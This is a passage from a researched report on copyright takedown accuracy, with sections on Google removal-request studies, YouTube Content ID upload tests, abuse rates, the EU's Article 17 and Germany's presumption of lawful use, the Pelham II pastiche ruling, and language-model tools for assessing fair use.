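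### Requests sent by hand

Urban and colleagues took a second sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search. Unlike the senders in the first sample, these were mostly individuals and small businesses complaining on their own behalf, and they seem to have made little use of software. Of the requests that did not come from one very busy sender, a quarter targeted social media and another 16 percent or so targeted personal websites and blogs.

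The error rate was much higher, with 70.2 percent of the requests raising serious questions. More than half of the sample came from that one sender, a woman in Sweden whom the researchers call Ella Miller. She was using copyright notices to remove message-board posts that she considered defamatory or threatening, and none of her requests was really about copyright. Among the others, 36.8 percent were questionable. The two figures fit together like this:

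52.9% (Miller) + 47.1% (everyone else) × 36.8% = 70.2%

The most common problem among the other senders was again that they used copyright requests for complaints about something else, which happened in 15.1 percent of requests. Some people wanted photographs of themselves removed for privacy reasons, and a French theme park asked Google to remove an image because it no longer suited the park's branding. In another 6.1 percent, the sender was the subject of the photograph, but the copyright usually belongs to the photographer. Possible fair use came up in 11.6 percent of requests, and more than half of those targeted news sites.

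Notices sent by hand were therefore wrong more often than those sent by bots, at least in these two samples. In an older study, Urban and another colleague, Laura Quilter, reviewed 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, when people still wrote and checked most of them individually. They found that 31 percent raised serious questions about the copyright claim. The categories have changed since then, so the comparison with 28.4 percent is rough, but automation does not seem to have made the average notice worse.

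Automation made the total number of questionable requests far larger. Of about 33,400 image-search requests in six months, 70.2 percent were questionable, or some 23,500. In the full archive, the share was 28.4 percent, or about 31 million. In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Karaganis said that "the problem with automation isn’t that it gets stuff wrong" but that nobody can review so many notices, so software sends them, other software receives them, and often no one looks at the page.

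### Objections to the study

Supporters of stronger copyright enforcement criticized the study as soon as it appeared. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, Madigan and Hartline objected that nearly all of the data came from Google Search and none came from sites such as YouTube or Facebook, where users post material. They are right that the percentages can't be extended to those sites. Urban and colleagues had given the same warning, which many journalists ignored.

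Google's share of the Lumen archive is large partly because few other companies send Lumen their notices, and partly because rights holders target Google. *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* reports that Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren analysed a large number of removal requests to Google Search. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) cites their observation that copyright holders normally concentrate on global intermediaries and leave local platforms alone. A sample of requests to Google is a poor guide to notices in general, but it covers a company that receives a great deal of enforcement.

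Madigan and Hartline add that when Google removes a search result, it is taking down its own link, so there is no affected third party to notify. US law roughly supports this view, since it doesn't require search engines to notify the owners of delisted pages, as Urban and colleagues acknowledge. But the owner of a wrongly delisted page is still affected, because the page loses visitors.

They also question whether the sample was random, because the researchers described building "tranches" of particular interest. This looks like a misreading, since the web-search sample came from the whole archive and the only tranche in the results is the set of image-search requests.

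Their best objection is that "questionable" does not mean wrong. More than half of the 28.4 percent consists of requests that poorly identified the work or the allegedly infringing material, which Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* dismisses as clerical errors. Some probably were, but a request that points to a page of search results, when only one item on the page allegedly infringes, can get everything else on the page removed too. The fair-use flags are weaker evidence, because they went mainly to mashups, remixes and cover versions, any of which may need a licence, and the reviewers did not do a full legal analysis of any of them.

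The 4.2 percent figure withstands criticism better. Madigan and Hartline say that it includes ambiguous cases, such as pages whose contents change over time. That objection is reasonable for lists of search results, which account for some of the mismatches, but weaker for a torrent that plainly contains a different film.

Both critics ask how so many requests could be bad when Google complied with about 97 percent of them. But a search engine that processes notices automatically can comply with a mistaken one. In fact, the two figures together imply that it did. If 97.5 percent of requests succeeded and 4.2 percent named the wrong work, the two groups must overlap:

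4.2% + 97.5% − 100% = 1.7%

If Google's overall compliance rate also held for the requests in the archive, at least 1.7 percent of them would have been both mismatched and successful, or about 1.8 million in six months.

Compliance rates still give some indication of how careful senders are. Daniel Seng examined 539,558 notices from 2001 to 2012, using the data senders had entered in Google's forms. Urban and colleagues cite his finding that Google acted on 96.2 percent of requests from its trusted senders, slightly less than its overall rate, and that the rate for three of those senders was below 86 percent. Trusted senders were evidently not always careful. Some of the requests Google didn't act on may have been duplicates, however, and form data can't show whether the page matched the claimed work.

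The Nova Southeastern University post emphasizes the study's funding. Google had given money to the American Assembly, the research institute at Columbia University where Karaganis worked, and the Sloan Foundation also contributed. Urban and colleagues say that neither funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. The post accepts this but argues that the researchers sympathised with Google anyway. That is a good reason to be wary of judgement calls such as whether a remix gets a fair-use flag, but a researcher's sympathies could hardly affect a check of whether *New Girl* is the same programme as *Girls*.

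The researchers were right to report the image-search results with and without the woman who had sent half of the sampled requests. The same post says they should have drawn a new sample instead, but the sample was random, so her share of it reflected her share of all the requests, and a second draw would almost certainly have produced about the same result.

In its 2020 review of the takedown law, the US Copyright Office gave little weight to what platforms and civil society groups had told it about wrongful notices, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The US Copyright Office Section 512 Study* (2020). The post also described the Office as dismissive of fair use generally.

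### Five billion requests in 2025

Google Search received more than five billion removal requests in 2025, about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. No one seems to have repeated the 2013 exercise on this newer traffic. What Google publishes is how it responded:

| Google's response | Share of 2025 requests |
|---|---|
| Removed the link | about 54% |
| Page was not in the search index | about 35% |
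| Someone had already reported the link | about 8% |
| Took no action | about 3% |

Google takes no action on a request when it spots a problem, so the 3 percent, or about 150 million requests, includes only the mistakes it caught. Every year some senders report Wikipedia entries, *New York Times* articles, dictionaries and government websites. According to TorrentFreak, Google is usually good at catching these errors if the site has a certain audience and reputation. Obscure sites have less protection, and if Google wrongly delists one, the 54 percent includes that mistake along with the proper removals.

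The 35 percent covers more than 1.7 billion links to pages that Google had not indexed. Takedown bots find or predict new addresses of pirate sites before Google's software reaches them. Google puts these links on a list that keeps them out of future results. Most of them may well belong there. But if a lawful page ended up on the list, its owner would have a hard time noticing, because the number of visitors from Google would not drop.

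Applying the 2013 error rates to these requests would also be risky, because the senders have changed. Music companies accounted for 44 percent of the requests in the 2013 sample. In 2025 one firm, Link-Busters, sent more than 3.2 billion requests, nearly two thirds of the total, mainly for book publishers. It concentrates on a small set of sites, mostly unauthorised online libraries, and TorrentFreak considers its record good. Because Link-Busters sends so many requests, the overall refusal rate can be low even if other senders are careless. In the extreme case where Google refused none of Link-Busters' requests, it would have refused about 8 percent of everyone else's.

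### Testing Content ID with known music

Outsiders can't review YouTube's claims the way Urban and colleagues reviewed notices, but they can upload videos and see which ones draw claims. TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* describes how a German music professor, Kaiser, did this on a small scale. He posted a video about one of his projects, with old recordings in the background, and received a claim in less than three minutes. The music was by the seventeenth-century composer Biber, in a performance first published in 1962 that was out of copyright in Germany. YouTube quickly restored the video when he objected. He then opened a test account, uploaded more recordings that he considered free to use, and received claims on Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner.

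His results show that such claims happen, but not how often. US copyright in recordings lasts 95 years, so the Biber recording may well have been protected in the United States, and the claim could have been correct there but wrong in Germany.

Bechtold and colleagues ran this kind of test as a proper experiment. The fullest public description of the design is in *IPSC* (2025), copyright scholar Rebecca Tushnet's notes on a conference talk by Bechtold. The team uploaded more than 10,000 private videos containing music whose copyright status they knew. Other users could not see the videos, so the claims almost certainly came from the matching software and not from people browsing YouTube.

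One part of the test used music that nobody should have claimed. The classical compositions were in the public domain, and the performers had released their recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let others use them. This part apparently included 793 recordings of 790 compositions by 49 composers. Content ID flagged 45 percent of the recordings.

Bechtold nevertheless said that the technology works well, which seems odd given that number. Part of the explanation may be that Content ID has trouble distinguishing one performance of Bach from another. Suppose a student releases a free recording of a Bach prelude, and a label has supplied its own recording of the same piece. If the software links the two, it has identified the prelude correctly, and the match might even count as correct on a test of matching accuracy. But a claim on the student's recording would still be wrong, because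 the label owns only its own performance and nobody owns the prelude.

The abstract attributes the 45 percent to "copyright trolls". By Tushnet's account, Bechtold said that one claimant, LatinAutorPerf, had made three times as many claims as the next most frequent, Universal. Someone in the audience objected that a troll over-enforces real rights, while someone who claims music they don't own is a fraudster. The count alone doesn't establish either, because careless rights data, or performances that sound too much alike, could produce the same claims without dishonesty. Whatever the cause, the claimant collects the advertising money, and Bechtold suggested that many uploaders don't complain because the video stays up.

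Another part of the study looked for missed claims, using 4,000 Spotify tracks chosen to cover different levels of popularity and both large and small labels. Content ID claimed 54.6 percent of them. Four companies made more than half of all claims. Tushnet recorded the claim rate for major labels as "37.5% higher" than for smaller ones. This probably means percentage points rather than percent, because the team's other figures are about 90 percent for major-label works and about half for the rest.

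*Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* argues that platforms' recognition software has gone from missing infringements to flagging too much. The upload tests found both problems at once, mostly affecting different people. The software wrongly flags a pianist's own openly licensed recording of Chopin but misses a repost of a small label's album.

It is harder to say how much of the 45.4 percent is a failure. A small label without direct access can pay a distributor to enrol its music, but Bechtold put the usual fee at 20 to 30 percent of revenue, which may not be worth paying for a track that hardly anyone copies. Tushnet also suggested that Spotify owns some of the music in its catalogue and may not care whether copies of it appear on YouTube, because nobody looks for it. If the sample included much of that music, the number of unclaimed tracks would overstate how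 many owners had wanted a claim and not got one.

The team also tested music whose copyright status depends on the country. Some compositions are out of copyright in the United States, where the term for older works is 95 years, but still protected in Europe. A claim on one of these should apply in Europe but not in the United States. YouTube flagged the music worldwide in 60 percent of cases. The software can limit a claim to the right countries, but only if someone enters them correctly, and a claimant who enters too many will usually collect more money.

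### Why 45 percent is not the error rate for claims

Bechtold and colleagues picked music that should not draw a Content ID claim and found that 45 percent of it did. Their experiment can't show what share of all Content ID claims are wrong, because that depends on how much of the music people upload is free to use.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 uploads, each containing one piece of music, Content ID would claim 45 percent of the free recordings and 55 percent of the protected ones, based on the rates from the tests. For simplicity, every claim on a protected recording counts as correct here.

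| Free recordings among the 10,000 | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Share of claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 5,445 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 4,950 | 8.3% |
| 5,000 | 2,250 | 2,750 | 45% |

The software behaves the same way in all three rows. Nobody outside YouTube knows the real mix, but people who put music in their videos probably choose current songs far more often than openly licensed recordings of Chopin. That would place YouTube nearer the top of the table than the bottom. If uploaders mostly use hits from major labels, which Content ID catches about 90 percent of the time, there would be more correct claims, and an even smaller share of all claims would be wrong.

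The table is also biased in the opposite direction, towards too few errors, because some of the claims it counts as correct would in reality be against reviewers who had quoted a song lawfully or people who had paid for a licence. The upload tests did not cover those uses, so even the right mix of music would not give the full error rate. The other common approach is to estimate errors from successful disputes, as Keller did to reach his minimum of about 0.3 percent, but this counts only the errors that somebody challenged.

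For some uploaders, though, the 45 percent figure matters more than the average for the whole site. A pianist who posts ten openly licensed recordings of public-domain pieces could expect four or five of them to draw a claim. Even if Content ID's overall error rate is very low, nearly all of her videos are of the kind it handles badly.

The finding that 45.4 percent of tracks were missed comes from a deliberately balanced sample, in which an obscure song counts as much as a famous one. People copy famous songs much more often, so the share of actual copies that go undetected is probably lower than 45 percent. The share of wrong claims is probably lower than measured for much the same reason.

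### False claims of ownership

Most of the errors described so far could be accidents, but YouTube also counts deliberate ones, at least on its public webform. YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report* distinguishes abuse from invalid requests. Abuse means YouTube's reviewers think someone knowingly made a false claim of ownership to get a video removed. Invalid requests come from misunderstandings or missing information, such as when a person uses a copyright form to complain about privacy.

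In the second half of 2022, abusive requests affected more than 5 percent of the videos that people asked YouTube to remove through its webform. The rate was more than 6 percent in 2025. YouTube says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools.

These percentages include requests that YouTube refused, so they are not the share of videos wrongly removed. They also leave out lies that reviewers missed and all honest mistakes. Leaving out honest mistakes affects comparisons with Urban and colleagues, who counted privacy complaints and trademark disputes as questionable. YouTube would normally call these invalid and exclude them from its abuse rate. Its figure would be higher, perhaps much higher, under the researchers' definition.

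YouTube justifies restricting access to Content ID partly by citing the abuse rates of two other limited-access tools, the Copyright Match Tool and the webform for bulk senders. In 2022 those rates were 0.5 percent or lower, much lower than the rate for the public webform. Both tools are for requesting removals, and the comparison includes no abuse rate for Content ID claims. The low rates suggest that restricting access may well keep most swindlers out, but they don't show how often approved partners claim music they don't own. That was the most common explanation Bechtold and colleagues gave for claims on free recordings.

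### Why the rates cannot be averaged

These rates can't be meaningfully averaged because they are shares of different things. Urban and colleagues divided by requests, Bechtold and colleagues by test uploads, and YouTube by videos that someone wanted removed. They also define errors differently. The midpoint between 4.2 percent and 45 percent is about 25 percent, which describes neither Google's notices nor YouTube's claims. Weighting the figures by volume wouldn't help, because the upload tests have no corresponding volume of real claims.

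| Source | What the rate is a share of | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and colleagues, web search | Requests in 2013, nearly all automated | The material is not the named work | 4.2% |
| Same sample | The same requests | Any reason for a person to check | 28.4% |
| Same authors, image search | Requests in 2013, mostly sent by hand | Any serious question about validity | 70.2%, or 36.8% without one sender |
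| Google Search, reported by TorrentFreak | All requests in 2025 | Google spotted a problem and took no action | About 3% |
| Bechtold and colleagues, free music | Test uploads that should draw no claim | Content ID made a claim | 45% |
| Same authors, Spotify tracks | Test uploads of protected music | Content ID made no claim | 45% |
| Same authors, reported by Tushnet | Test uploads of music free in the US but protected in Europe | The claim applied worldwide | 60% |
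| YouTube, public webform | Videos that people asked it to remove in the second half of 2022 | Reviewers suspected a deliberate false claim of ownership | Over 5% |

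## Whether software can recognise fair use and other lawful copying

The upload tests on YouTube used recordings that were either free to use or protected, so the results could be judged without considering how the uploader used the music. In a review, a parody or a lesson, that use can determine whether the copying is lawful, but a fingerprint does not show how a recording is being used.

### What a match shows about the four factors

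A ten-minute review of a two-hour film might play 20 seconds of one scene and explain why the editing is bad. Content ID can correctly match the clip to the studio's reference file. The match provides the film's title, the name of the company claiming it, and the start and end of the overlap. A US court applying the four fair-use factors would also consider the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the film.

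The reviewer's best argument is her purpose in using the scene, and the match contains no information about that purpose. A court would consider her commentary on the scene, which the matching software registers only as audio that resembles no reference file.

A match is more helpful for judging the nature of the work. Courts protect fiction and music more strongly than factual material, and once the software has identified a work, anyone can look up which kind it is. But this factor rarely decides a case.

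A match is best at measuring how much was used. Twenty seconds is about 0.3 percent of the film and 3 percent of the review. But courts also consider how important the copied part was. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted only about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, partly because those words were the heart of the book. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), it accepted that a parody may need to copy the heart of a song so that listeners recognise what it is mocking. Copying the best-known few seconds of a work therefore doesn't always count against an uploader.

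The last factor is the effect on the market. YouTube can count the review's viewers, but not how many of them would otherwise have bought a ticket. The reason for a lost sale also matters. If the review convinces viewers that the film is terrible, the studio loses money but has no copyright complaint. The law is mainly concerned with sales lost because people watched the copy instead, and hardly anyone would watch 20 seconds of a two-hour film as a substitute for the whole.

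Suppose someone else uses the same 20 seconds to liven up a ten-minute holiday video. That use has a much weaker claim to be fair, but the software gets the same information: the film, its owner, the 20 seconds matched and the length of the upload. Any rule based only on the match must treat the two videos alike. If the review is lawful and the holiday video isn't, the rule will be wrong about one of them.

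Shenkman and colleagues distinguish matching from prediction, in which a model learns from labelled examples to identify features of new material, such as nudity or a particular object. In 2021 they thought that predictive models, like matching software, were poor at judging context. They pointed out that the same photograph of baked goods could be innocent in one setting and an offer of illegal drugs in another. They recommended that no law require automated filtering.

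### How parodies and other videos have fared

Parodies are a good test, because they often copy a recognisable part of a song for a purpose the law may protect. Erickson and Kretschmer, two copyright researchers, followed 1,839 music-video parodies that people had uploaded in 2012. Over four years, 40.8 percent of them disappeared. Copyright notices accounted for 32.9 percent of those removals, so the share of all the parodies lost to copyright was

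0.408 × 0.329 = 13.4 percent, or about 250 videos.

A related study by Jacques and colleagues, which Erickson and Kretschmer summarise, attributed 32.1 percent of removals to algorithms and 6.4 percent to manual action. On those figures, software made about five in six of the copyright removals.

Erickson and Kretschmer say that many of the parodies should have qualified for copyright exceptions, but they don't claim that all of them should have, and no court ruled on the individual videos. A singer who puts new words to a hit may be mocking the song or using its tune to joke about something else, which is harder to defend in the United States. The 13.4 percent therefore measures how often copyright enforcement removed this kind of video, and the share it removed wrongly is smaller by an unknown amount.

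Gray and Suzor (2020) started with a random sample of 76.7 million videos from across YouTube. Every ten seconds, their program requested 50 videos published about a minute earlier. Two weeks after publication, it checked whether each video was still available and, if not, recorded the reason YouTube gave. *Algorithmic copyright enforcement on YouTube* (Gray and Suzor, 2019), an interim version of the study, described the method when the sample was 59 million videos.

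They then trained a language model called BERT to sort the videos by title and description. After they had labelled about 5,000 examples by hand, it classified more than 93 percent of the test videos correctly. The final study used it to pick out about 13 million videos in four categories:

- Full films had very high removal rates, and the highest rates of account closures and removals for breaking YouTube's own rules.
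- Sports videos also had very high rates, for highlights as well as live streams.
- "Hacks", which are tutorials on getting round copy protection, had high rates, but mostly under YouTube's rules.
- Gameplay had low rates. Games companies mostly left these videos alone, and when one did disappear, the claim usually came from the owner of some music in it.

Across the whole dataset, videos were most commonly removed by their uploaders, followed by account closures, Content ID blocks and, last, formal takedown notices. In the interim version, copyright removals totalled 508,406 videos, including about 80,000 blocked in the country where the researchers had their server. Gray and Suzor give this as 1.2 percent, but it is 0.9 percent of 59 million, so they probably used a smaller base.

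The parodies' 13.4 percent is more than ten times as high, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the parodies had four years to disappear and the random videos had two weeks.

Gray and Suzor couldn't tell which removals were wrong, because a video title such as "best goals of the season" doesn't show whether a coach is analysing the goals or someone has just copied them from television. They also counted only videos that became unavailable, which leaves out monetisation, the most common result of a Content ID claim.

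Videos that people edit in advance to avoid a claim are missing too. According to the EFF, reviewers and teachers often use the shortest example instead of the best one, and music critics rarely play the songs at all. A video that has already passed can also receive a claim years later because of a new reference file or a change in the software.

### Building in some leniency

Software that can't judge purpose could still leave short clips alone. In 2001, before YouTube existed, the legal scholars Dan Burk and Julie Cohen proposed something similar for copy-protection software, which would by default permit the sort of copying that people customarily regard as fair. A trusted third party would hold the keys for anyone who needed more. In 2007, a group of digital-rights organisations proposed that a filter should block a video automatically only if its picture and sound both matched the same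 work, and that work made up nearly all (for example, 90 percent) of the upload.

The film review would pass that test easily. A pirated two-hour film followed by 15 minutes of gameplay would also pass, because the film would be only 89 percent of the upload. A second limit, on how much of the film anyone may use, would catch the pirated copy, but no limit on length can distinguish the review from the holiday video. A minimum match length lets some infringing clips through in order to reduce wrong claims. That may well be a worthwhile trade-off, but it doesn't enable the software to recognise fair use.

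Burk was more sceptical by 2019. He argued that an algorithm for fair use would gradually change what fair use is, because people would get used to whatever the software allowed. That seems plausible, given that Harry Brewis cut up his *RWBY* video to get it past Content ID.

### Article 17 and Germany's presumption

The European Union tried to protect lawful uploads in the same law that pushed platforms towards filtering. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive covers services that make money by organising and promoting large amounts of material uploaded by users. These services need permission for the protected works their users post. The European Commission's *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024) sets out three conditions that a service without permission must meet to avoid liability. First, it must make its best efforts to get a licence. Second,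 it must make its best efforts to keep works off the service when their owners have supplied the necessary information. Third, it must act quickly on notices and try to stop the same material from returning. Services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million are exempt from the second condition.

Article 17(7) also bars these efforts from blocking lawful uploads, and it lets users rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. A platform therefore has to block copies of a film while leaving up reviews that contain parts of it. Brieske and Peukert (2022) describe widespread agreement that Article 17 often forces platforms to use automatic recognition, and that no technology then available could judge an upload's lawfulness to the standard the law requires.

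Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duties as a threat to free expression. In April 2022, in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), the Court refused, but only because it read the safeguards strictly. It held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would violate freedom of expression, and that a platform doesn't have to block an upload if it would need to make an independent legal assessment to know that the upload was unlawful. Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17*, a post for the directive's fifth anniversary, explains that under this ruling protecting lawful uploads takes priority over blocking unlawful ones, because platforms must ensure that lawful material stays up but need only make their best efforts to block the rest.

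Germany had already turned this priority into a rule that software can follow. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2021, presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of someone else's work, combines it with other material, and either uses only a small amount or carries the user's statement that the law permits the use. A small amount means up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or a 125-kilobyte image, and the uploader must earn little or nothing from it. The platform has to keep such an upload available until it has decided any complaint. However, trusted rights holders can get an upload blocked at once if a person has checked it and the use seriously harms their business.

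The reviewer's 20-second clip is too long to count as a small amount in Germany, but she can keep her video up by marking the clip as a lawful quotation. The holiday-maker could falsely make the same statement, but would risk losing the right to use the procedure. The German rule changes what happens to the videos while nobody knows which is lawful, without requiring the software to understand either of them.

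### What Article 17 has changed

In *The impact of the German implementation of Article 17 CDSM Directive*, Brieske and Peukert examined the terms and public copyright policies of eight services, including YouTube and TikTok. These documents show what the services promised users, but they are weak evidence of what the software does.

Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *Mandate to overblock?*, tried to measure removals directly. They took 83,676 German and French videos that another team had catalogued in 2019 and looked for them again in 2022. Of these, 6,311 were unavailable, but YouTube named a copyright complaint as the reason for only eight. That is certainly too few, because YouTube labels some copyright removals as something else; when it closes a channel after three strikes, for instance, it lists its videos under account deletion. They therefore also counted videos with a deleted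 account or no stated reason if they belonged to categories that attract many claims, such as music and film. This brought the total to 2.17 percent of the sample.

Excluding videos that had become private, about 64 percent of the German removals were probably related to copyright, compared with 40 percent of the French ones. Dergacheva and Katzenbach think the most plausible explanation is that Germany adopted Article 17 first, though they accept they can't prove it.

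This explanation is doubtful because the two countries' laws differed in this respect for only about a tenth of the three years studied. France adopted the rules on 24 November 2021, less than four months after Germany. The study also counts most unexplained disappearances of music videos as copyright removals, so a gap could appear simply because the German sample contained more music videos. And it would be odd to expect more blocking in Germany, because its version of the law was designed to prevent it.

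They also measured how evenly YouTube channels were spread across categories, using an index that adds up the squares of the categories' percentage shares. A higher number means less variety. The index rose from 958 to 1,225 in Germany and from 972 to 1,055 in France. But YouTube stopped using several channel categories, including Gaming and Sports, between the two measurements, and that change would affect the index even if YouTube had removed nothing.

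Other evidence suggests that wrongful blocking is fairly rare. Keller wrote in 2021 that "overblocking is real", but he was less worried by June 2024. He notes in the Wolters Kluwer post that uploaders used YouTube's faster appeal for blocked videos 94,343 times in the second half of 2023, and that about 45 percent of these appeals failed. That leaves roughly 50,000 unjustified blocks, or 0.005 percent of the 1.02 billion claims in those six months.

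However, most of those claims didn't block anything. If at most 10 percent did, the rate among blocking claims would be at least

50,000 ÷ 102,000,000 = 0.05 percent,

which is ten times higher but still small. It includes only blocks that someone appealed against. Keller now thinks that disputes over advertising money affect users far more than blocking does. Article 17 is not much help with those, because the safeguard in Article 17(7) is about keeping lawful uploads available, and a monetised video is available.

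Researchers now have more data because a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to report moderation decisions to a public database. *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2024) reports that YouTube had submitted more than 946,000 decisions involving intellectual property by August 2024. This count doesn't show how many of the decisions were right.

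The clearest effect of Article 17 has been on the law itself. Before the directive, only nine member states had fully adopted the exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. By 2024, 23 of the 26 states that had implemented the directive had done so. But COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for users' rights, reports that several countries allow these uses only on content-sharing platforms, so a parody could be lawful on YouTube but not on the parodist's own website. European Pirates, a political party that has long opposed filters, complains in its *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026) that one country may protect an upload that another suppresses.

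The Commission could not review the directive before 7 June 2026. In May it asked for evidence by 25 June, with an outside study to support the review, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). A second consultation, from 29 September to 3 November, concentrated on AI, piracy of live events, payment for recorded music, and research, according to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*. Article 17 was not among its topics. The Commission might propose new legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published its review report.

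### Twenty-two years over two seconds of music

Article 17 protects pastiche, but the word's meaning in EU law was unclear until April 2026, when a dispute over a music sample clarified it. The producer Moses Pelham had used a two-second rhythm from a 1977 recording by the German band Kraftwerk, and two of the band's founders sued. The litigation has lasted nearly 22 years, according to De Bandt's *Pelham II (C-590/23)*.

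German judges repeatedly disagreed about the Kraftwerk case. IPPT's *CJEU*, a report on the case, records that Kraftwerk won at first instance and on appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent the case back, Kraftwerk won again, and the Federal Court upheld the result. The Federal Constitutional Court then quashed the judgments, after which the Federal Court twice asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

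In the second of those rulings, *Pelham II*, the Court held that pastiche is not a catch-all exception for creative reuse. Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026) sets out a two-part test. The new work must evoke an existing one while being noticeably different from it, and it must use recognisable elements of the original in an artistic or creative dialogue with it. Hidden imitation doesn't qualify. The Court left the German courts to apply this test to the sample.

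IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) explains that the artist's actual intention is irrelevant under the ruling, which might make the task easier for software. The test is whether a person who knows the original, and has the necessary understanding, would recognise the new work as a pastiche. A program still needs to recognise a dialogue between two pieces of music, and a fingerprint match is evidence only that one of them contains part of the other.

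### Language models as copyright lawyers

Language models were much weaker than they are now when Brieske and Peukert reported agreement that no technology could do this. A current model can read a transcript, look at frames from the video and write a passable argument about each of the four factors. That removes part of the old technical limit, because software can now interpret the reviewer's commentary instead of treating it only as unmatched sound. It is harder to establish how often such a model reaches the right conclusion.

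Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025), in *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a prototype for people whose videos have received takedown notices. The user describes the dispute or uploads a document about it. The program then searches a collection of 209 US fair-use cases, which a language model has divided into the facts, the discussion of each factor and the conclusion. It gives each possible precedent a score:

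score = a × similarity of the text + b × citations + c × rank of the court

The user chooses the weights a, b and c, which add up to one. A language model, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, then works through the factors using the best precedents. The formula includes citations because an ordinary text search tends to find cases with similar facts but little authority. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that using citations can undervalue an important recent decision, such as the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, because it has had little time to collect them.

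The researchers used 20 real complaints as a preliminary test set and reported that their method found more authoritative cases than a standard search did. That result concerns legal research. The program's verdicts could not be checked against court rulings because none of the 20 disputes had ended in one.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, apply a similar approach to European law. Their system, PSALM, has a language model compare two texts on points such as plot, character and narrative voice, and then apply separate tests for parody, pastiche and quotation. They used it on the output of Llama 3.2 models they had trained on historical Dutch literature, but it has not been used to filter uploads. They say that legal experts still need to check how its scores relate to infringement. The pastiche test may already need revising, because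 it follows criteria that a Court adviser proposed before *Pelham II*. The adviser thought the purpose of the imitation was irrelevant, whereas the Court required a recognisable dialogue with the original.

Scharrenberg and Sun cite a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that language models can do legal reasoning at all. The models identified things like logical fallacies and missing premises with scores of 0.68 to 0.74 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is the maximum. Both models are long out of date, and finding a fallacy is a different task from deciding whether a review has used too much of a film. A proper test would have a model judge complete uploads that courts, or several copyright lawyers working separately, had also judged. It would then compare how often the model agreed with the lawyers to how often the lawyers agreed with one another.

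YouTube's published description of Content ID includes no fair-use check between finding a match and claiming the video. A US appeals court held in *Lenz v. Universal* that rights holders must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice, but a Content ID claim is not a takedown notice.

Even a good model would make mistakes that mattered. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 claims are against lawful uses, and that a model judges lawful and unlawful uses correctly 90 percent of the time. (Both numbers are invented.)

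| | Model releases the claim | Model upholds the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50 lawful uses | 45 | 5 |
| 950 unlawful uses | 95 | 855 |

The model would release the claims against 45 of the 50 lawful videos, but it would also release 95 correct claims, about two thirds of all those it released. Rights holders would object, with some reason. A platform could instead have a person review the 140 claims the model marked as doubtful, and leave the videos alone until that person had decided. That would mean reviewing only 14 percent of claims, but still 350 million a year at YouTube's 2025 volume.

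### Missing facts, disagreement and money

Some of the facts that determine whether copying is lawful are not in the video. A reviewer may have bought a licence, or the studio may have sent her the clip to publicise the film. No model can work that out from the pictures and sound. The platform could ask her when she uploads the video, as Germany's law effectively requires, and she could attach the licence. Harm to the market is more difficult to assess, because neither she nor the platform knows what viewers would otherwise have paid for.

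Disagreement among judges is a different problem. Courts have argued for two decades about two seconds of rhythm, and until they finish, a model's answer on that sample can't be simply right or wrong. US judges have also reached different results on whether companies may train AI systems on protected works. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) reports that two judges in California accepted fair-use defences in 2025, while a court in Delaware rejected one and an appeals court upheld that rejection in September 2026. The facts differed, so this may not be pure disagreement, but the outcomes would have been hard to predict. Many cases are easier than these heavily disputed ones, such as a reviewer playing 20 seconds of a film and talking about them, and a model could be useful even if it got only the easy cases right.

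If checking whether a claimed video was lawful cost one cent, checking all 2.5 billion claims in 2025 would have cost $25 million. YouTube's totals for 2022 to 2024 imply that it was paying rights holders about $1.5 billion a year through Content ID, so this is less than 2 percent of what they received annually. Human review would be far more expensive. At a dollar per claim, reviewing the 350 million doubtful claims in the invented example would cost $350 million. Checking only claims where the match covers a small part of the upload would reduce both costs. But whenever a check found that a monetised video was lawful, the advertising money would go to the uploader instead of the rights holder, and YouTube would have paid for the check without earning anything extra from the video.

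## What the dispute and appeal figures show

YouTube does not check most Content ID claims for fair use, so the main public evidence of their quality is how uploaders respond. In 2025 uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of 2,502,941,368 claims, or 0.51 percent, according to Van der Sar. They won 67.42 percent of those disputes and 75 percent of their appeals. Only 10,698 claims, about one in 234,000, reached a counter-notice, and fewer than 1 percent of those, at most about a hundred, led to a lawsuit.

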